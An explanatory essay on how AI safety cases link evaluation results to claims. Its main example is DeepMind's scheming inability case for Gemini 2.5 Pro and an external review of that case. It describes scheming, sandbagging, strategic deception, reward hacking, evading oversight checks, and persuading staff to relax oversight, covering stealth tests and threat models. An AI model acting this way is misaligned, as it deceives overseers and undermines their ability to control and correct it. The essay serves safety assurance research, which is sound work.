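# From Evaluation Results to Safety Claims: Evidence Incorporation in AI Safety Cases

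## Safety cases, and the difference between evidence and argument

A safety case is an organised body of reasoning and evidence meant to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies that run reactors, railways, aircraft and oil platforms write safety cases, and developers of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day) have begun to write them too. Much of the evidence in an AI safety case is test results. Evidence incorporation is the part of the argument that explains why a particular result, or any other record, supports a particular claim. This part is easy to leave out. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined a case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found evidence attached directly to claims with no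 argument in between.

Safety cases began in the nuclear industry, when British engineers wrote them for reactor designs after the Windscale fire of 1957. Legislation introduced in 1965 made them compulsory. The offshore oil industry adopted them after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. According to *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015), reportable accidents in the British offshore industry had fallen by more than 75% within a decade.

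The early nuclear cases were narratives about a design and its rationale. In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor whose emergency shutdown system relied on computers, and the engineers had no good way to fit computers into the narrative. So, as Rushby recounts, they began to require an explicit argument for how the evidence met the safety goals. But in 1995 Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, whom Rushby quotes, complained that they had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to find the reasoning, so that "the onus on discovering the argument was on the reader".

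Not every safety case is a good one. After a British Nimrod aircraft crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry concluded that its safety case had missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) links that failure to confirmation bias, in which people who start out believing a system is safe look for evidence that agrees with them.

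For airliner software, by contrast, the DO-178C guidelines list 71 objectives for the most critical code, and a manufacturer produces evidence for each. The guidelines do not explicitly explain why meeting these objectives makes the software safe. Rushby reports one defence of this approach: as of 2015, investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to faulty software, as distinct from faulty requirements. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that frontier AI has no comparable standard. It has no comparable record either, so its developers can support a safety claim only by explaining why their evidence justifies it.

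### Claims, arguments and evidence

Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) is a notation for drawing a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The basic elements come from Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a short guide by the firm that developed the notation. A landlord who wants to show that the smoke alarm in a rented flat works could use them like this:

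| Element | What it is | In the landlord's case |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false | "The alarm will sound when smoke reaches it." |
| Evidence | A record of an observation, test, analysis or expert judgement | A log entry for 12 May: pressed test button, alarm sounded |
| Argument | The reasoning that explains why evidence or lower claims justify a higher claim | "The button sets off the same circuit and horn that smoke sets off." |
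| Side claim | A further claim that must hold for the argument step to go through | "Smoke can get into the sensing chamber, and the sensor detects it." |

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the main alternative, uses a similar tree in which claims are rectangles called "goals" and evidence items are circles called "solutions" (*A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns*, 2024).

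Real cases stack many such steps, and the difficulty often lies in the side claims. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a proposal for a stricter form of CAE, gives an example from software testing. The claim that a test process is sound rests on three lower claims: the method of judging test outcomes is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the software under test is the actual software. The conclusion follows from those three only with the side claim that nothing else could spoil the test, and that side claim needs its own evidence.

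Authors use different terms. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose 1950s model of argument influenced the pioneers of these notations, used "warrant" for the reasons that link data to a claim. Some later writers use "warrant" or "side-warrant" for what the table lists as a side claim.

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim, its evidence or the link between them may fail. Defeaters come in three kinds, and the landlord could meet any of them:

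- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. Last winter a pan caught fire, smoke filled the hallway, and the alarm stayed silent.
- An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the claim. The test button puts no smoke into the sensing chamber, so the alarm would sound on 12 May even if a decorator had painted over the vents. It may still work perfectly well; the test just gives little reason to think so.
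- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence itself. The landlord filled in the log for every flat in the building without visiting any of them.

Each kind of problem needs a different repair. Better record-keeping would not fix the problem of the silent alarm, and a truthful log would still leave the painted vents untested. Bloomfield and Rushby use "undercutting" somewhat more broadly, to include evidence that is relevant but insufficient, such as a test campaign that stopped early.

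### Why a record cannot be a premise

A claim is a statement that is true or false, while evidence, in Bloomfield and Rushby's account, is a description of an observation or experiment, or a pointer to one. The difference matters because logical inference starts from claims. The international standard on the structure of assurance cases (the general term for safety cases and their counterparts for properties such as security), ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, *Systems and software engineering* (2022), defines an inference as a step that derives a claim from a list of claims. A log book, a spreadsheet of scores or a folder of transcripts is not a claim, so nothing follows from it until someone states what it shows.

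A log book entry such as "Alarm sounded" is a sentence that can be true, but it becomes a premise only when somebody asserts it and answers for it. That person vouches that the landlord was there, that the entry refers to this flat, and that the noise came from this alarm and not the neighbour's. Their assertion is a claim, and the log is the evidence for it.

Even then, the landlord has established only that the alarm sounded when the button was pressed on 12 May. A tenant cares only whether it will sound when smoke reaches it. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) makes the same distinction between a claim about what the evidence is and a claim about what it means. The first is usually easier to establish, and almost everything that could go wrong in the landlord's reasoning is in the step from the first to the second.

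*Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2025), the vocabulary part of the same standard (15026-1), defines an assurance argument as an artefact that links evidence and assumptions to a claim in a given context. A note adds that the argument "explains 'why' the evidence supports the claim and how the evidence is relevant". By this definition, a line on a diagram from a test report to a claim is not yet an assurance argument, because it records that somebody thinks the two are connected but doesn't explain why.

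Part 2 of the series also defines an evidence item as more than the bare record, with four fields: the artefact itself, the scope within which it applies, its uncertainty (including the credibility of the source and the accuracy of the measurement), and its assumptions. A developer who cited an AI test score in this form would have to state which version of the model was tested, which tools it had, and how much the score might change on a second run. These details can support an argument, but they do not replace it.

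Hawkins treats safety arguments as mostly inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the claim probable without proving it. Bloomfield and Rushby want reasoning steps to be deductive wherever possible, so that the higher claim must be true if the lower claims and side claims are. They argue that an inductive step can leave a doubt unstated behind the word "supports", whereas an author who has to make the step deductive must write the doubt out as a side claim, which a reviewer can challenge. This makes the case longer and may add side claims that nobody knows how to establish. Even in this stricter scheme, the lowest step, from a record to a claim, documents a human assessment that the evidence is persuasive. There is good reason to put that assessment in writing, because no rule of logic justifies the step.

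Adelard describes the argument element as optional in the basic form of CAE, and allows developers to link evidence directly to a claim where the approach is straightforward or the intended audience understands it well. This seems sensible for an interlock and its design documents, for example, but is much harder to defend for tests of AI models, where specialists disagree about what a given result means.

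### Capability evaluations and inability arguments

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Evaluators write a set of tasks, give the model the tools it needs, such as a command line or a web browser, and score its attempts. The resulting test artefacts are task files, transcripts of what the model did, scores and usually a report. All of these are evidence in the sense above, but none of them is a claim about safety.

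Developers can use such results to support an inability argument, that a system is safe because it lacks a capability needed to cause the harm. Barrett, Fox and colleagues contrast this with two arguments for systems that have the capability: a control argument, that safeguards will stop the system from causing harm, and a trustworthiness argument, that the system can be relied on not to cause it. Their worked example concerns criminals who use a model for hacking. The top claim, that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", is supported by two lower claims. One is that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, and the other is that it would give no uplift (roughly, no added ability) to attackers who use conventional methods, "in any realistic setting even absent safeguards".

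A claim about "any realistic setting" covers settings nobody has tried, while evaluators can record only a finite number of attempts in settings they built themselves. Success is also easier to interpret than failure. A model that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can break into that network, but a model that fails may lack the skill or may have failed for another reason. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues raise this problem about one of DeepMind's tests, a long strategic task meant to measure stealth. A model would also be expected to do badly on it if it were weak at planning, exploration or managing risk. Because an inability argument depends on failures, it needs an explanation of what they mean more than most arguments do.

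People sometimes disagree about whether a result supports a safety claim or undermines it. Suppose a model tries once to break into each of 20 practice networks and succeeds on 3. One reader takes the 15% success rate as evidence of inability, reasoning that a model that fails 17 times out of 20 would be little use to a criminal and so adds little danger. Another reader takes it as a warning, because attackers can cheaply rerun the model. If every attempt on a network had an independent 15% chance of success, ten attempts would have about an 80% chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80).

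Both readers have read the score correctly, but each relies on an unwritten side claim. The first assumes that attackers will not keep trying. The second assumes that the networks are about equally hard and that failed attempts are due to chance. If the model would instead get into the same 3 easy networks every time and never into the other 17, repeated attempts would not help an attacker. The test makes only one attempt per network, so the score is the same in either case.

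## A worked case: DeepMind's scheming inability argument and its external review

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which includes a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case is about scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Phuong and colleagues argued that the model lacks the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by scheming, even if it had such goals. They did not try to show that it has no such goals, which would be much harder.

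### The argument, step by step

The argument turns on stealth, which is the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness, which is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting in which the model runs. These definitions come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), where the company also restates the argument in brief. The fuller version, as described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, goes like this:

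1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth, because it does worse than people on a suite of five stealth evaluations.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks basic situational awareness, because it fails a suite of eleven situational-awareness evaluations.
4. So Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two abilities.
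5. So Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming.

Step 1 rests on a comparison with human employees. Phuong and colleagues reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans. DeepMind considered three threats, namely sabotage of code, research, and decisions.

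Step 4 claims only that the model lacks at least one of two abilities, stealth and awareness. If severe harm requires both, lacking either one rules it out, so the conclusion still holds if one suite of tests is misleading. This margin for error is smaller than it would be if the suites failed independently, because the same problem could spoil both. The model might underperform on purpose, or better supporting software might bring out abilities that DeepMind's set-up missed. If each suite had a 10% chance of being misleading, independent failures would make both misleading only 1% of the time, and shared causes would raise that figure.

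The reviewers objected to the argument's either/or form, which the guidance they applied discourages, and recommended that DeepMind show that the model lacks both stealth and situational awareness. They pointed out that a model with stealth but no situational awareness could still do harm if its prompt supplied the relevant information, and that a model with awareness but no stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. These are reasonable objections to step 1, but not to the either/or form, which is fine if step 1 is true. If either ability alone could be enough for severe harm, step 1 is false and DeepMind would have to rule out both.

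### The tests and their results

In the stealth evaluations, the model has to achieve a devious objective without raising suspicion. In one, it handles customer-support tickets and can work faster by breaking the company's rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. The situational-awareness evaluations test whether the model can reason about itself as an agent running in a particular environment. In many of them, the model can finish its task only if it notices that one of its own settings is blocking the task and changes that setting.

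All sixteen are proxy tasks, which evaluators can run safely and which stand in for a capability they cannot test directly. DeepMind could not, for example, responsibly let a model try to sabotage a company.

DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 50 attempts at each evaluation, with supporting software that prompted it to reason in steps and reflect on its progress.

| Suite | Evaluations | Gemini 2.5 Pro's results |
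|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | 11 | No successes on 8; highest success rate on any evaluation 42% |
| Stealth | 5 | Low success rates on 3; about 44% and 35% on the other 2, similar to human performance |

For stealth, DeepMind compared the model with a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks. For situational awareness, it set a threshold pass rate. According to Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, DeepMind called its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and said that its human baselines were very few and noisy and "should be taken with a pinch of salt".

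### How the reviewers worked

Six people reviewed the argument, each spending about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce; City St George's, University of London; and SaferAI. Between them they had experience of safety assurance, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluations, though some had never worked on a safety case.

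DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top-level claim before the project started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the review team relied on published documents. It had no access to any hazard analysis or system model that DeepMind might have kept internally.

Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts. Two of them then took one branch of the argument each, checked it element by element for defeaters, and criticised each other's work. The team set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to offset any confirmation bias on DeepMind's part. This is a sensible way to find faults, but a team with the same brief would probably find plenty wrong with any safety case, so the number of faults listed is weak evidence of how this case compares with others.

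Appendix H of the review lists seven ways the case departs from the rules of CAE notation. One is that key terms lack precise definitions. DeepMind's paper does not define "severe harm", for example, so the reviewers had to define it themselves, as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also found that "top human-level stealth" and "basic situational awareness" needed side claims to specify their scope.

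The last entry on the list, "No evidence incorporation", concerns the missing argument between evidence and claims. The reviewers cover it in one short paragraph, using as examples two nodes on the stealth branch of DeepMind's diagram that both support step 2.

### Two claims with nothing between them and the evidence

Node C1.2.1.1 is the claim that "the proxy tasks reflect stealth ability required in real-world scheming". DeepMind cites the evaluations as evidence. The task files show what the model had to do, but they cannot show that a model capable of sabotaging a research project would also do well at a customer-support job with occasional checks. The two tasks might require the same skills, or the support job might be harder for reasons unrelated to stealth. The claim needs an argument connecting the two, and the diagram doesn't include one.

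DeepMind observed that Gemini 2.5 Pro often failed to reason through its situation and find a credible strategy, and sometimes struggled with planning. Some of its low scores may therefore reflect poor planning more than poor stealth. DeepMind's conclusion might still hold, since a model that cannot plan arguably cannot scheme either. But that would be a different argument, and it would no longer hold once planning improved, which developers are working hard to achieve.

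Node C1.2.1.2 is the claim that "Model X has lower performance on proxy tasks than humans". DeepMind cites the model's evaluation results and the human baseline results as evidence. The reviewers asked for an explanation of why both sets of results are robust enough to support the comparison, even though comparing two numbers may seem to need no argument.

That request is fair because the baselines are few and noisy. Suppose three people attempted a task and scored 30%, 60% and 90%. A model that scored 44% would be below their average of 60% but ahead of one of them, and a fourth volunteer could raise or lower that average considerably. The claim also needs a rule for combining the five tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as people on two of them, so "lower performance than humans" is not true of every task. DeepMind might mean the average, the number of tasks on which the model trails,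 or the tasks it considers most relevant, and it would need to justify whichever it chose.

In DeepMind's favour, step 2 requires only that the model fall short of *top* human-level stealth. If the model does worse than ordinary volunteers who were really trying, it almost certainly does worse than the most skilled people. It could also match ordinary volunteers on two tasks and still fall short of the best. This argument might well justify the comparison, at least on the tasks where the gap is large, but it would need to include details of who the volunteers were and how hard they tried.

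DeepMind ran the tests on a March 2025 preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro but drew its conclusion for versions up to June. The diagram refers only to "Model X" and "Deployment Y", so it has no place to explain why results from one version apply to another. DeepMind later gave such an explanation for Gemini 3 Pro, which it had tested in an earlier version. It said that its general capability evaluations had found no material difference between that version and the final one, so it expected similar performance. The explanation is only about a sentence long, but it gives a reviewer something to check.

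### Whether the text of the paper fills the gap

A diagram is a summary, so it would be unfair to fault DeepMind for omitting details from its diagram that its text explains. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues compared the diagram with the text at several points.

The diagram's top-level claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The text's claim is more modest and easier to defend, since it is repeatedly limited to harm through scheming, and the abstract uses the softer phrase "almost certainly incapable". The reviewers understood, however, that DeepMind had chosen the diagram's broad wording deliberately, because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

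The diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" for the claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, which helps support step 1. The reviewers found no formal threat model, worked examples, case studies or data in the text. The closest thing was a short paragraph comparing AI systems with human employees, which they called an intuitive analogy. The analogy depends on AI systems being overseen at least as closely as employees and resembling them in the ways that matter for oversight, and the paper establishes neither.

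The reviewers also offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code, sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and lost over $460 million. Knight Capital's loss is a weak example because it falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were also accidents. That a very damaging change can get past ordinary controls counts against DeepMind's claim, but the incidents do not show how often those controls would miss a deliberate one.

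To support the claim that a scheming model needs at least basic situational awareness, the diagram cites "expert consensus", and the text refers to an essay by Ajeya Cotra and a paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues. The reviewers accepted that Cotra's essay supports the need for some awareness in deliberate scheming, but noted that it does not set a minimum level. They also objected that Ngo and colleagues discuss failures that require no awareness, such as reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how developers score it. This objection counts against the broad claim in the diagram, but much less against the narrower claim in the text, because reward hacking need not involve scheming.

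So for step 1, the text contains reasoning that the diagram omits, but that reasoning is less substantial than the diagram's labels suggest. For the two stealth nodes, by contrast, the reviewers recommended either a wider set of tests or a new argument explaining why the proxy tasks generalise and why failing them is informative.

DeepMind explains in prose why many of the tests are relevant. According to its later summary, the agent can complete one situational-awareness task only by noticing a limit in its own configuration and changing it. To get the best score on the customer-support test, it must understand how the checks work. These explanations show that success requires the ability being tested. But an inability argument needs the converse, that a model with the ability would succeed, and such a model could still fail for other reasons.

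### The doubts DeepMind listed itself

DeepMind knew about many of these problems. Of the twenty defeaters in the reviewers' list, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues mark ten as ones that DeepMind had already noted:

| Step in the argument | Doubts that DeepMind noted |
|---|---|
| 1. Severe harm needs both abilities | A model might have some other superhuman ability that lets it cause harm without triggering oversight. It might act too fast for human overseers. It might have more opportunities to cause harm than a human, and so need less stealth. Oversight of AI systems might be weaker than oversight of people, especially if they produce large volumes of code. Economic incentives might lead a developer to weaken it. |
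| 2. The model lacks stealth | The tests might be too hard or too specific to generalise to sabotage of code or research. The results might understate what the model can do. The human baselines are very few and noisy. |
| 3. The model lacks situational awareness | The tests might be too hard or too specific. The results might understate what the model can do. |

Evaluation results might understate a model's ability. The model may be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test, or poor elicitation may mean that evaluators fail to get its best performance. Scores may also rise later with better scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and organises its work.

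The table shows that DeepMind had acknowledged the difficulties behind the finding in Appendix H, though its paper reaches its conclusion without resolving them. At node C1.2.1.1, the missing argument would have to explain why the tests generalise, and DeepMind had written that they might not. At node C1.2.1.2, it would have to explain why the human comparison is robust, and DeepMind had written that the baselines were noisy.

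Overall, DeepMind considered the defeaters important but expected the case to hold for "immediate successors" of the tested models over about four months. The reviewers replied that DeepMind had neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable, and that nobody can accept the risks of a case with open defeaters. That last rule is very strict. Anyone who writes a safety case honestly will have some doubts left, and rejecting a case because of an acknowledged doubt could encourage developers to acknowledge fewer. Elsewhere, the reviewers allow doubts to remain if the developer has assessed, communicated and accepted the risk they carry. This seems a better standard, but DeepMind's paper does not meet it either.

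The reviewers added doubts of their own. They noticed that DeepMind had mainly tested the model alone, and that most situational-awareness tests were variations on changing a configuration file. They rated the test results as only weak support for claims about real deployments.

### Whether the reviewers applied the right standard

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues judged the safety case as if DeepMind had used it to decide on a deployment. DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but the reviewers said they could not tell whether the company had relied on it in deciding to deploy the model or had written it as exploratory research. They listed fourteen purposes DeepMind might have had, including building a template for later cases and inviting outside feedback.

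If the paper was a research exercise, some of the criticism is too harsh, because research papers aren't expected to include a hazard log. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which contains the company's rules for assessing severe risks, provides good evidence for this reading. It describes the capability thresholds for misalignment as "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and sets no explicit risk acceptance criteria for them.

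The choice of method also matters, because Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, co-authored both Assurance 2.0, the framework the team applied, and the CAE guidance against which it checked DeepMind's diagram. Someone who helped design a method is well placed to apply it correctly, but is also likely to see departures from it as faults. The objection to the either/or step is probably an example. The complaint about evidence incorporation depends less on the method, because a reader who has never heard of CAE could still ask why we should believe that a model which fails these tests lacks the ability. DeepMind's own list of doubts prompts the same question.

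The reviewers also found the argument clearly presented and the evaluations thoughtful, commended DeepMind for open-sourcing them, and called the paper unusually explicit about its structure and some of its own defeaters. They wrote that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind. This seems right, since outsiders could identify the two unsupported nodes only because DeepMind had published the structure of its argument. A company that published only a few scores and a claim that its model was safe would have given reviewers much less to criticise.

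### What DeepMind did with the argument afterwards

DeepMind kept using the argument, which weakens the defence that it was only research. In November 2025, DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 3 of 11 situational-awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. (The same document refers to five stealth evaluations in one passage and four in another.) External testers had found a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. DeepMind concluded that this propensity was very unlikely to cause severe real-world harm because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness.

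DeepMind still called the approach nascent and attached no explicit risk acceptance criteria to it. But it was relying on low test scores to set aside a worrying finding about a model's behavior. An argument used for that purpose should have to explain why the low scores show inability, whatever the argument was first meant to do.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a model card published in February, reports that the model succeeded almost 100% of the time on three situational-awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. It did this in Deep Think mode, which uses more computation. Its performance on the other challenges was inconsistent, so DeepMind judged that it remained below the alert threshold, the level meant to give early warning of a dangerous capability. It performed much like Gemini 3 Pro on stealth.

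None of this refutes the 2025 case, which DeepMind had expected to hold for only about four months, but it does affect how the argument would work for a later model. If that model passes the situational-awareness tests, step 3 fails and the conclusion depends entirely on step 2, the stealth branch. Both of the reviewers' examples of missing argument came from that branch, and DeepMind had warned about its human baselines there.

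Google DeepMind revised its rules again in April 2026. The new *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) moves misalignment out of its separate exploratory category and sets a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. When a model reaches this level, DeepMind will periodically assess the misalignment risk that remains after safeguards. The external review is dated ten days after the framework, and the framework's list of changes does not mention it.

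The new framework gives low scores a more formal role. If a model reaches none of the framework's capability levels, DeepMind will treat its risk as acceptable on the inability argument that "it should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. DeepMind commits to writing a safety case for models that reach the higher, "critical" levels, but the framework does not require one for a model that falls below every level. A developer could therefore rely on low stealth scores to deploy a model without writing the argument that the reviewers found missing.

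## What an evidence-incorporation argument must contain

The argument that the reviewers found missing at DeepMind's two stealth nodes has a standard place in CAE. Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, analysed the structure of real cases and derived from them a set of reusable argument steps, called blocks. There are five, and the landlord from the first section could use all of them:

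| Block | What the step does | In the landlord's case |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | "Every alarm in the building works" becomes one claim per flat. |
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "The alarm is loud enough" becomes "The alarm reaches 75 decibels at the pillow." |
| Calculation | Computes a value in the claim from other values | The battery's capacity and the alarm's current draw give a battery life of 14 months. |
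| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another taken to be equivalent | "The alarm will sound when smoke reaches it" becomes "The alarm sounds when someone presses the button." |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a record to a claim | The log supports "The alarm sounded when the landlord pressed the button on 12 May." |

Decomposition, concretion, calculation and substitution all connect claims to other claims, so a reviewer can ask whether the higher claim follows logically. Evidence incorporation connects a record to a claim. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) describe it as a bridge from observation to logic and say that assessing it requires epistemology, the study of when a belief is justified.

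Having only five blocks makes it easier to see what justification each step needs. A decomposition needs a side claim that the list of parts is complete. A concretion needs a reason to think the precise version still covers what people cared about in the vague one. In related guidance, the Alan Turing Institute considers broad goals, such as "the outputs of our system are explainable", too general to link directly to evidence.

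*Trusta* (2023), a paper on drafting assurance cases with language models, points out that authors often merge blocks. This saves space, but placing a test score directly under a claim about a model's ability combines evidence incorporation with substitution, and can leave out the reasons for both steps.

### The test oracle

Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of evidence incorporation in their proposal for Assurance 2.0. Engineers run random tests on software to support a claim about its reliability, as they do for some nuclear systems. A test oracle checks whether each output is correct. If the oracle misses errors, even a thousand passes are weak evidence of reliability. The safety case therefore includes the claim that the oracle is sound, supported by evidence that engineers extensively validated it against the previous version of the software.

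The value of this evidence for the current version depends on whether the requirements have changed, because the oracle compares outputs with them. In the example, they have changed "a little", so the old validation gives the engineers no information about how well the oracle judges outputs against the changed requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the evidence has no value without more information about the oracle and the requirements.

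That verdict seems too harsh. The old validation would probably have exposed a fault in how the oracle handles an unchanged requirement, so it still rules out some faults. It is worthless only for the requirements that changed. A careful author could split the claim in two, one for the unchanged requirements and one for the changed ones. The old validation would support the first, with a side claim that the changes don't affect how the oracle handles the unchanged requirements. The engineers would then need to validate the oracle again only for the changed requirements, which is less work than starting over.

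AI evaluations have the same problem when a program or another model grades the attempts. A developer may have carefully checked the grader against transcripts from an older model, but those checks do not show how the grader would grade a strategy the older model never tried.

### Relevant and trustworthy evidence

The oracle example shows one way evidence can fall short. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) at Adelard offer a more general pattern in the safety argument templates they wrote for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which cover autonomous vehicles that use machine learning.

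The pattern connects a report to the claim "Evidence demonstrates X" through two lower claims, that the evidence purports to demonstrate X and that the evidence is trustworthy. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues also ask for confidence that the evidence is relevant, which their diagram treats as one aspect of trustworthiness. It is better to keep relevance separate, because evidence can fail on one without failing on the other. A log entry that the landlord invented would be relevant if it were true, while an honest record of testing the neighbour's alarm is trustworthy but irrelevant.

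For an AI evaluation, an author would have to establish all three:

- **The evidence purports to show X.** The report gives the score that the safety case cites. Anyone can check this by opening the report, but it is worth checking, since a report might give only an average where the case refers to a single task.
- **The evidence is relevant to X.** The score comes from the model, task and conditions that the claim mentions.
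- **The evidence is trustworthy.** The evaluators ran the test as they described, the scoring program worked, and nobody altered the results.

Good process, competent people, adequate security and version-tracking tools can all support trustworthiness. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Assessing Confidence in Safety Evidence* (Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues, 2014) likewise lists the tools and technique behind a piece of evidence, and its creator's experience, among the factors that can affect an assessor's confidence.

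Bloomfield and Rushby put most of these matters into a single side claim about provenance, meaning where the evidence came from and how it was obtained. For a software test, this claim covers whether the engineers tested the real product, whether the oracle and measuring equipment were trustworthy, and whether the engineers followed a sound procedure correctly. They recommend packaging the results with this information, outside the argument, and adding a cryptographic checksum so that later changes can be detected.

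They also observe that what looks like a single piece of evidence is usually a collection. For example, "Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the stealth tests" summarises 250 attempts, 50 at each of five tasks. Someone had to decide how to count attempts in which the software crashed or the model ran out of time. If the evaluators rerun some attempts, the summary may change, and so may every claim that depends on it.

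### From something measured to something useful

Even relevant and trustworthy evidence directly supports only a limited claim. In their templates, Bloomfield and colleagues state that evidence should attach only to a claim it directly demonstrates, which they explain as an "agreed fact". Any further inference needs its own step in the argument. One way to apply this rule is to ask whether two people who disagree about the system's safety would both accept the claim after reading the record. If they would, the evidence can attach to it directly.

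Bloomfield and Rushby call such a claim the measured claim. A substitution step normally connects it to a useful claim above it, meaning one that matters for safety. They describe substitution in general terms as showing that property A of one description of a system ensures property B of another. Often only the system changes, as in an argument that a released model will score as its preview version did, or only the property changes, as in an argument from test results to reliability.

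Suppose engineers run 299 random tests on a piece of software and it passes them all. That result is a measured claim, and they want to use it to support the useful claim that the software works at least 99% of the time. If the software failed 1% of the time, it would have only about a 5% chance of passing 299 independent tests (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05), and a higher failure rate would make the chance smaller still. So the engineers can rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with about 95% confidence. Almost all of the doubt about this conclusion is in the side claims it needs, which are that the tests resemble the demands the software will meet in use, that they are independent of one another, and that the test oracle catches every failure.

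Bloomfield and Rushby also use a case from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its aircraft, so it examined planes that had returned from combat. It found 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage, 1.55 in the fuel system and 1.11 in the engine. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the engine needed the armour, rather than the fuselage with its greater density of holes, because the sample included only planes that had survived and many of those hit in the engine had crashed.

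Bloomfield and Rushby correct the argument by changing the measured claim from "the fuselage is the part with the heaviest damage" to "the fuselage is the part that can survive the heaviest damage". By their own rule, the new claim is too strong, because nobody measured what a fuselage can survive. The measured claim should be that, of the three parts, the fuselages of returning planes had the most holes per square foot. Inferring survivability from that requires a side claim that enemy fire hit all parts of the plane about equally often. If gunners rarely hit engines, a lack of holes there would be weak evidence about whether planes survive engine hits.

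Barrett, Fox and colleagues likewise use substitution to convert "something measured" into "something useful" in their safety case about criminals who use a model for hacking. This is usually the harder of the two steps for AI evaluations. A developer can generally show that a model failed a set of test tasks, but needs a reason to treat those tasks as equivalent to a real attack before concluding that the model would fail at that too.

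### Two uses of the same name

Authors use "evidence incorporation" to mean either a short step in which evidence directly supports a claim or an explanation of why the evidence is good enough. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) uses the first meaning, defining the block as "evidence supports the claim, with emphasis on direct support", and the Adelard templates use the same words. Bloomfield and Rushby use the second meaning in the oracle example, where they describe an argument for evidence incorporation as one that documents a human assessment that the evidence is persuasive. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* also uses the second meaning, for the question of why DeepMind's results are robust enough to support a comparison.

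The two uses are compatible only if the claim is a measured one, because the explanation is then mostly about provenance and can be short. In the oracle example, "the oracle is sound" is a useful claim rather than a measured one, so under Bloomfield and Rushby's later scheme the argument would need two steps, with "the oracle agreed with the old requirements in these checks" as the intermediate claim.

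This affects how DeepMind should respond to the review. The reviewers asked for an evidence-incorporation argument at node C1.2.1.1, the claim that the proxy tasks reflect the stealth needed for real scheming. If DeepMind took "evidence incorporation" to mean direct support, it might add a box saying that the task files support the claim. The diagram would then look complete, but the task files alone cannot establish the claim. The node needs a substitution argument, with evidence incorporation used only at the bottom to establish what the tasks contain.

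Automated drafting could spread the confusion. The language-model prompt in *Trusta* defines the block as one that "incorporates evidence that directly supports the claim". This definition doesn't call for an explanation of how the evidence supports the claim, so a model that follows it may leave one out.

### Warrants and confidence arguments

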